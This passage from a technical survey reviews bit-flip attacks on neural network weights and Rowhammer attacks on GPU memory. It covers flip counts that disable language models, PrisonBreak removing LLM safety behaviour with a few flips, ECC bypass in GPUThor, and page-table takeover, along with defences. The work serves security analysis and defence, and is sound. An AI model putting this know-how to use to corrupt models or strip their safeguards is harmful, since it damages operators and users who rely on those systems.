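Later attacks aimed to cause specific misclassifications. In *T-BFA* (2020), Rakin, He and colleagues flipped 27 bits to make ResNet-18 classify every picture of a hen as a goose, although accuracy on the other categories fell to 59%. Other attacks flip bits to install a backdoor, which makes a network misclassify any image that contains a certain pattern. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early backdoor attacks needed 84 and 12 flips.

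### One flip in a language model

A single chosen bit flip can disable a language model with billions of weights. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In BF16, one flip reduced each model to zero accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. When the attack could flip bits only in eight-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task.

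The search excluded flips that moved a weight outside its layer's normal range, so a check for unusually large weights would not catch these attacks. In BF16, the group found between 7 and 62 damaging bits for each model and task. The true number is probably much higher, because of this exclusion and because the search tested only a short list of candidates.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped the signs of weights chosen mainly by size. Two flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, from 78% to 0% on 50 maths problems, while 27 random sign flips left it at 70%. The smaller Qwen3-4B was harder to break. Thirty chosen flips in its first five blocks hardly affected it, but 14 chosen from all layers reduced its accuracy to zero.

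An attacker who wants the damage to go unnoticed seems to need more flips. In *SilentStriker* (2025), an eight-bit Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths problems dropped sharply at about 20 flips, while its text remained fairly natural. Flips can also remove safeguards. According to *TFL* (2026), the PrisonBreak attack made language models produce harmful content with fewer than 25 flips.

The damage varies greatly between models and between methods of choosing bits. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, selected 64 bits with each of five methods and flipped each bit alone in three models with eight-bit weights. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits selected by four of the methods lowered accuracy by a tenth or more. In Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 bits selected by one method cut accuracy by at least half.

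On Llama 2 7B, the same method raised perplexity from about 8 to at least 1,000 for 61 of the 64 bits. Accuracy shows the damage less clearly. Only one bit cut it by half or more, but the intact model scored only 47%, so even a fall to the guessing level of 25% is a loss of just under half.

### An attack without the parameters

Most of these searches need a copy of the victim's weights. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a public model of the same architecture instead. The attack reduced four-bit language models to roughly chance accuracy with 1 to 24 bit flips, but the attacker still had to flip exact bits.

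*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that requires knowing only the network's architecture. Networks with low-precision weights usually keep a few small groups of numbers in higher precision, including biases (constants added to a layer's results) and the weights of normalisation layers. In ResNet18, one random flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in the eight-bit weights. The attack can therefore use a flip anywhere in the high-precision groups.

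The group tested five image classifiers, a network that recognises spoken commands, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. When every attempted flip succeeded, the attack reduced the six classifiers to chance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips for every model.

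Random flips across all parameters were much less harmful. After 64 flips, the median accuracy of most models had barely changed, and no language model fell to chance accuracy in more than 12.5% of runs. The high-precision groups hold less than 0.04% of a language model's bits, so 64 random flips would hit them in fewer than 3% of runs. Many of the collapses must therefore have come from flips outside those groups, perhaps in the scale factors stored with the eight-bit weights.

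An accidental flip in a bias could do the same damage as a deliberate one, and a simulation that corrupts only the low-precision weights would leave out such flips.

### The powers that simulations grant

An attack simulation can change a bit directly in a file or a running program, but an attacker on a real machine would need several capabilities to do the same. Roy and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming that any bit can flip. They cite a figure of only 0.05% for the share of memory cells that are vulnerable, in positions that differ from chip to chip, and point out that trying to flip one bit often flips others too. Their own attack starts from a map of the flips that a particular chip produces.

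The weights may also change or move after the attacker has chosen the bits. The defence in *ObfusBFA* (2025) causes this by transforming the deployed model with random numbers the attacker doesn't know.

| Power granted to the attacker | Studies that relax it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the exact weights | Almalky and colleagues use a public model of the same architecture; Abumandour and colleagues use only the architecture; Hong and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows nothing about the model |
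| Exact placement of the chosen bits over weak memory cells | Abumandour and colleagues accept any bit in the high-precision groups; Hong and colleagues include a "blind" attacker with no control over where a flip lands |
| Ability to flip any bit in either direction | Roy and colleagues allow only the flips and directions measured on a chip; Abumandour and colleagues also simulate memory with few weak cells |
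| No side effects | Roy and colleagues include the unintended flips in their calculations |
| No ECC | None of the studies above simulates it |
| Weights that stay in place and keep their values | Abumandour and colleagues let the victim continue training; *ObfusBFA* lets the victim transform the model |

The original attack by Rakin and colleagues assumes an attacker with all six powers, as do *T-BFA* and *SBFA*. The attack by Galil and colleagues needs no test data, but it still assumes the attacker can read and change the stored weights.

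The assumption that an attacker can place flips exactly is more realistic for memory with many weak cells. One gibibyte contains 262,144 pages of 4 KB. If 0.05% of cells can flip, about 131 pages have a weak cell at any given position, so an attacker who controls placement could probably find one for a single chosen bit. In the most resistant memory that Abumandour and colleagues simulated, only one cell in 100 million can flip. The chance of finding a place for one exact bit is about 0.3%, and for 28 exact bits it is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. Their own attack would have at least a 95% chance of landing at least one useful flip. In simulations with this memory, it reduced models to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never did.

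Continued training does not reliably stop the attack. The group trained the six classifiers for 50 more passes through the data and flipped up to four bits at the start of each pass. Four of the models still fell to chance accuracy in every run, but ResNet50 did so in only 44% of runs because training repaired some of the damage between flips.

ECC would change many of the results. A SECDED code corrects one flip per word, so it would undo the single flip in *SBFA*, and the 13 flips in ResNet-18 if they were in different words. An attacker would need at least three flips in one word, in a pattern that the code fails to detect, and the extra flips could change neighbouring weights. Rakin and colleagues cite work in which Rowhammer got past ECC, so it isn't a complete defence.

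ECC also doesn't protect against an attacker who can write to memory normally, because the memory controller computes valid check bits for the new value. Galil and colleagues include such attackers, for example malicious software with high privileges. But that software could also replace the whole model, so needing only two flips mainly helps it avoid detection.

### Why study the worst case

Worst-case analysis can bound the damage from faults even when the fault rate is unknown. If no set of three bit flips in a network's weights can change its answer, then no accident that flips three of those bits can either. This is useful because manufacturers publish few failure rates and because bit faults aren't independent.

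An attack can't provide this guarantee, because a better search might find a more damaging set of bits. A guarantee requires testing every possible flip or a mathematical proof. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, developed a method for such proofs. It calculates bounds on what a network could output if any one parameter changed, for all inputs in a given region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, a second method solves it exactly. They tested networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, which is tiny compared with a language model, against attacks of one to four flips, and could prove most of the networks safe for the inputs they examined.

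Researchers can also use worst-case tests to compare protections. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers against both random and chosen flips. Keeping weights within a narrow range during training helped against both, as did training with random bit errors. A network trained on chosen errors as well had an error rate of 26% after 320 chosen flips, compared with over 90% for an unprotected network. Rakin and colleagues had earlier found that training with chosen flips didn't help. Stutz and colleagues attribute their better result to a more effective attack, which gives the network harder errors to learn from.

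Such rankings can be misleading if the test uses only one attack. Aegis, a defence that takes the network's output from a randomly chosen layer, made the 2019 attack need up to 38 times as many flips. Against the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, it raised the median for ResNet18 only from four flips to six. That attack mostly corrupts numbers near the start of the network, so the damage reaches nearly every layer that might produce the output.

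The attacks also show where a small amount of protection would help most. When Almalky and colleagues protected the weights that their search had found in Mistral 7B, a new search needed more flips to break the model. The high-precision groups are another obvious place to add protection, since they are so small that a second copy would take little memory.

### The missing probability

The main objection to worst-case fault models is that they don't estimate how likely the damage is. A failure rate depends on the average harm from faults, and an attack shows only an extreme case.

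An experiment in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. It flipped random bits in the eight-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in 10,000. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of these trials one at a time, they found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. Suppose that one such critical bit caused every collapse. With n critical bits in the model, the chance that at least one flips in a trial is

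1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

This equals 26/500 when n is about 180. The weights have roughly 680 million bits, so a random flip would hit a critical bit about once in four million attempts. An attacker who knew the critical bits and could flip any of them would need only one attempt.

At the neutron error rate given earlier for on-chip memory, 10⁻¹⁵ per bit per hour, one of the critical bits in a single copy of this model would flip about once every 600 million years on average. A lasting memory defect could corrupt a critical bit far sooner, but only if it occurred where one was stored.

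The feasibility of a deliberate attack depends on whether someone can obtain the capabilities it requires on a particular machine, and hardly at all on the natural error rate. Zhang and colleagues believe that attacks that flip several bits are very time-consuming and unlikely to succeed in practice, so their proofs assume by default that an attacker can change only one parameter.

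## Bit flips induced in real memory by an attacker

An attacker who wants to flip bits in a real machine would most likely use Rowhammer, which can corrupt someone else's data in neighbouring rows of memory. Researchers first did this in a graphics card's own memory in 2025, and by 2026 one group could also bypass ECC. All the graphics cards successfully attacked so far use GDDR6 memory. No published attack appears to have flipped bits in the HBM of a data-centre GPU, the type of memory used to train large models.

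### Why only some cells flip

A memory cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals, about every 23 milliseconds on the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card. Reading a value activates the whole row that contains it, and each activation slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. A bit flips if its cell loses too much charge before the next refresh.

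Newer memory tends to need fewer activations to flip a bit. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cite minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a type of memory common in phones. They measured 12,300 for the A6000.

Most cells keep enough charge to hold their value, but manufacturing differences leave a few weaker ones, in positions that vary from chip to chip. A weak cell normally flips in only one direction because leakage can only drain its charge. The flip is from 1 to 0 in cells where charge represents a 1, and from 0 to 1 in cells where it represents a 0. The values in surrounding cells also affect how easily a weak cell flips.

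For neural networks, the dangerous cells are those that turn a 0 into a 1, because the highest exponent bit of nearly every weight is 0.

Memory manufacturers have added a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and the attacks on GPUs exploit this limit.

### Early attacks on real memory

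The first Rowhammer attacks on neural networks targeted the main memory of ordinary computers, where attackers could not choose which bits to flip as freely as in simulations. In the DeepHammer attack of 2020, Yao, Rakin and Fan searched for harmful bits only among those that the machine's weak memory cells allowed them to flip. They still reduced the accuracy of 12 types of network to that of random guessing within minutes.

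In 2021, Tol, Islam and colleagues pointed out that simulated backdoor attacks often flip several bits close together, whereas an attacker on real memory could make about one usable flip per 4 KB page. They therefore spread the changes across the network, and installed a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by flipping ten of its 2.2 million bits. The network fills about 67 pages, enough for ten flips at one per page.

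### GPUHammer: eight flips in a graphics card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested three GPUs with ECC off: an A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6, a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6, and a cloud A100 with HBM2e. They attacked four memory banks on each card for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips, each in a different row, and the other two cards had none. Six of the flips turned a 0 into a 1.

Eight flips in four banks correspond to 16 per gigabyte, or about one weak cell in 540 million. Even the most resistant memory that Abumandour and colleagues simulated had one weak cell in 100 million.

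The count is low partly because the attack could activate each row only about 16,000 times between refreshes. It had to divide its activations among many rows to evade TRR. Five of the eight cells needed between 15,000 and 16,000 activations to flip. The attack therefore found only the weakest cells, and many others might have flipped with more activations per row.

Lin and colleagues then attacked five image classifiers that used FP16 weights. They placed each network at up to 50 random positions in memory, so that a weak cell held a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. This took about 30 minutes per network and involved no search for the most harmful bits.

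They tried four of the flips that turn a 0 into a 1. Two hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and either one cut the accuracy of all five networks from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. On average, eight placements were enough to remove more than 99% of a network's accuracy. The other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The position of the weak cell within a number therefore mattered more than the choice of weight. None of the flips lined up with the highest exponent bit of an FP32 number, so they did little harm to FP32 networks. The highest exponent bit is in the same position in BF16 as in FP16, so the two harmful flips should also harm networks with BF16 weights, and would change the values more.

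The attack requires several conditions:

- The attacker can run programs on the victim's GPU. Lin and colleagues assumed that the two take turns of 250 milliseconds and that their data stay in memory between turns.
- Both have data in the same memory bank.
- The attacker has already found the weak cells on that particular card.
- The victim's program receives memory that the attacker has just released. The group used RAPIDS, a memory manager that reuses released memory immediately.
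- ECC is off.

Two of NVIDIA's sharing options rule out the second condition. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each user separate memory channels, and the company's confidential computing mode assigns the whole GPU to one customer.

ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since no two were in the same word. On the A6000, ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and took up about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA said in a July 2025 security notice that ECC mitigates the problem, as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

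### From weights to access controls

Three attacks published in 2026 target the GPU's page tables instead of a network's weights. Page tables translate a program's addresses into physical locations and so determine what memory the program can reach. The GPU stores these tables in its own memory, so Rowhammer can corrupt them. One suitable flip can give an attacker control over a page table and therefore access to all of the GPU's memory.

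After that, the attacker can change as many weights as they like with ordinary writes, which ECC does not catch. A fault model based on a few flipped weight bits no longer describes what can happen to the network.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere and Ada generations and found that nearly all their A6000s were vulnerable. They produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank, about 64 times as many as GPUHammer. Their attack gives an ordinary user's program access to all memory on both the GPU and the host computer. It requires ECC to be off, which they describe as the default for GPUs with GDDR6.

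GeForge produced fewer flips, but one suitable flip is enough. *GeForge* (Wan) also reports flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Like GDDRHammer, the attack can reach the host's memory only if the computer's IOMMU is off. This hardware unit restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, and it is off by default in BIOS settings, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

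In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of an A6000's host computer even with the IOMMU on, although ECC still had to be off. They also copied secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from the GPU's memory.

One attack on image classifiers changed a single branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix operations, and reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. Because the attack did not change the weights, a checksum of them would not have revealed it.

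Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. The group also found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, so this condition also occurs outside the laboratory.

### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

ECC stopped all these attacks, but not *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which concentrated far more of the activations on the rows next to the target. CyberInsider (2026) reports about 110,000 activations between refreshes, 6.6 times the number in earlier GPU attacks. With ECC off, the attack produced 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer.

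| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC setting | IOMMU setting for control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | Off | Does not attack the host |
| *GDDRHammer* | Nearly all tested A6000s | Off | Off |
| *GeForge* | A6000, RTX 3060 | Off | Off |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | Off | On or off |
| *GPUThor* | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On or off | On or off, depending on the type of error |

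More flips make it much more likely that two of them fall in the same ECC word. If n flips land at random among w words, the expected number of pairs in one word is about

n² / (2w)

Ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double errors. GDDRHammer's 129 flips per bank would produce fewer than one double error on an entire 48 GB card, which explains why ECC was enough against it.

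Lin and colleagues counted the double and triple flips within each 16 bytes, which they believe is the size of an ECC word on these cards. The expected values below come from the formula:

| Card | Flips in four banks | Expected double flips | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
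| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The flips are scattered almost at random, so a model of independent flips fits this attack fairly well, though it fits poorly for the lasting defects in HBM, which cluster in rows and columns.

The group could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, attacking four banks caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error. That is about one detected error per hour, while each H100 on the Delta supercomputer had one per 88,768 hours. The Hacker News reported an earlier version of the results, in which the attack caused one every two hours.

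Even during a deliberate attack, ECC turned about 99% of the errors it couldn't correct into crashes. The estimate of the silent error rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. In that event, three bits flipped in one word, and the ECC flipped a fourth and reported a successful correction, as SECDED theory predicts.

A textbook SECDED decoder doesn't change the data when it detects two flips, but the A6000 often changed more bits, leaving between two and 13 wrong bits, with an average of about five. Programs on the GPU could also keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them.

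Accidental double errors could presumably have the same effect. Most simulations assume that a detected error stops the program before it can use the wrong value. On these cards, the program might finish several calculations with it before crashing. An ordinary training job would discard those calculations when it restarted from a checkpoint, but an inference server might already have sent part of an answer to the user.

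NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code that these cards use. Lin and colleagues infer that 8 check bits protect each 128 bits of data. However, a code needs at least 9 check bits to correct every single flip and detect every double flip in a block of that size. Either the real layout is different, or the code misses some double flips.

The silent error and 26 of the 94 detected errors could be used to take control of page tables. Preparing the attack on a particular card took four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes. The detected errors gave control of the host only when the IOMMU was off, but the silent error did so even when it was on.

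An attacker can also crash the card repeatedly. These GPUs lack the error containment of the A100 and H100, so every detected error ends all running programs and forces a reset. If each reset took 18 minutes, the card would be unavailable almost a quarter of the time. After 18 hours, the A6000 had run out of spare rows in one bank and reported itself as eligible for replacement.

### Defences after GPUThor

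NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA advises operators to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, review how users share GPUs, and monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and replacements of faulty rows. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre products where security matters most and warns against relying on ECC alone.

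Monitoring should catch most attacks of this kind, since a card that normally goes years without an uncorrectable error would have one every hour. It is less reliable against a careful attacker. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors largely stops increasing after a few thousand, and silent errors don't trigger row replacement. An attacker could also rent the card before the victim does and look for weak cells then.

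Stronger error-correcting codes would help, but they would use more memory and reduce speed. Another option is memory that counts the activations of every row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before any cell can flip. This would address the cause directly, but a driver update can't add it to existing cards.

### Does Rowhammer work on HBM?

Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues found bit flips in all six HBM2 chips they tested on programmable circuit boards, outside any GPU. Vulnerability varied considerably between chips and between the stacked layers within each chip. At least one chip had an undocumented defence that tracked frequently activated rows. Lin and colleagues cite a minimum of about 20,000 row activations to flip a bit in HBM2, based on tests of this kind.

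A test board gives researchers direct control over the memory, whereas an attacker on a GPU has to work through its caches, memory controller and built-in defences. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, but this is fairly weak evidence that the A100 resists such attacks. On the A6000, its patterns gave each row only about 16,000 activations between refreshes, and a similar number on the A100 might have been too low to flip bits in HBM.

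Lin and colleagues ran a better test with GPUThor. They used it on one gigabyte of memory in an A30, a data-centre GPU with HBM2, and found no flips even at the highest intensity. They suggest that HBM may have a different form of TRR or may not be vulnerable at all. However, they tested only a small part of one card's memory, using patterns they had designed for GDDR6.

ECC inside the memory chips probably also masks single flips in the A100 and H100, according to *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint page of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams. The teams expect that future attacks could get past this protection by flipping several bits at once.

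Attacks have so far failed on some cards with GDDR6 as well as on those with HBM. GPUThor failed on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6, and on several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation. The type of memory alone therefore doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable.

### Where the attackers' assumptions hold

The table compares the main assumptions behind attacks on weights with four common ways of running neural networks:

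| Assumption | Dedicated training cluster | Shared cloud GPU | Workstation | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can run code on the card | Only an insider or after a break-in | Yes, if customers take turns | If the user runs an untrusted program | If the device runs outside software |
| ECC is off | Normally not | Sometimes | Often | Often, or the device has none |
| The attacker can place weights over weak cells | Not shown | Shown with one memory manager | Possible with the same manager | Not shown on AI accelerators |
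| The memory has weak cells | Not shown for HBM in a GPU | Yes, on some GDDR6 cards | Yes, on some GDDR6 cards | Yes, in some LPDDR memory |
| The weights stay the same | No | Yes, until a reload | Yes, until a reload | Yes, until a reload |

A dedicated training cluster fits the assumptions worst. Its GPUs usually have HBM with ECC enabled, and outsiders can't run programs on them. The weights also change at every step. Many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy and make a new 16-bit copy from it each time, so a flip in the 16-bit copy would last only one step, although its effect on the gradients could remain. Anyone with enough access to run Rowhammer on such a cluster could probably do more damage by changing the training code or data.

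A shared cloud GPU can meet all five conditions, but only if the card is one of the vulnerable GDDR6 models and the provider lets customers take turns on it without separating their memory. GPUHammer demonstrated the attack on a workstation that imitated this kind of sharing, so it doesn't show how many cloud services are exposed. Large language models often occupy whole data-centre GPUs, which leaves no room for another customer.

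ECC would stop attacks like GPUHammer on such a service, but GPUThor shows that ECC can't guarantee safety. The Toronto group therefore advises against sharing these GPUs between customers, according to The Hacker News. Reloading the weights would undo a flip in them, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had already gained control of the page tables or the host.

Customers don't usually share a workstation, so an attacker has less reason to flip bits in someone else's weights. The attacks on page tables are a more serious concern, because an untrusted GPU program running on a vulnerable card could take control of the entire computer, even if the machine isn't running a neural network. Turning on both ECC and the IOMMU would block most of the demonstrated attacks, though not the one that used GPUThor's silent error.

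Edge devices, such as phones and robots, are harder to assess. The GPU studies from 2025 and 2026 tested workstation, laptop, consumer and data-centre cards instead. Some edge devices have no ECC, and researchers have already used the graphics processor built into a phone chip to flip bits in the phone's LPDDR memory. NVIDIA's 2025 advice to turn on ECC also covered its Jetson boards for robots and other devices, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. An attacker might be able to start an attack from an app downloaded to a phone, but has no easy way to start one on a device that runs only its maker's software.
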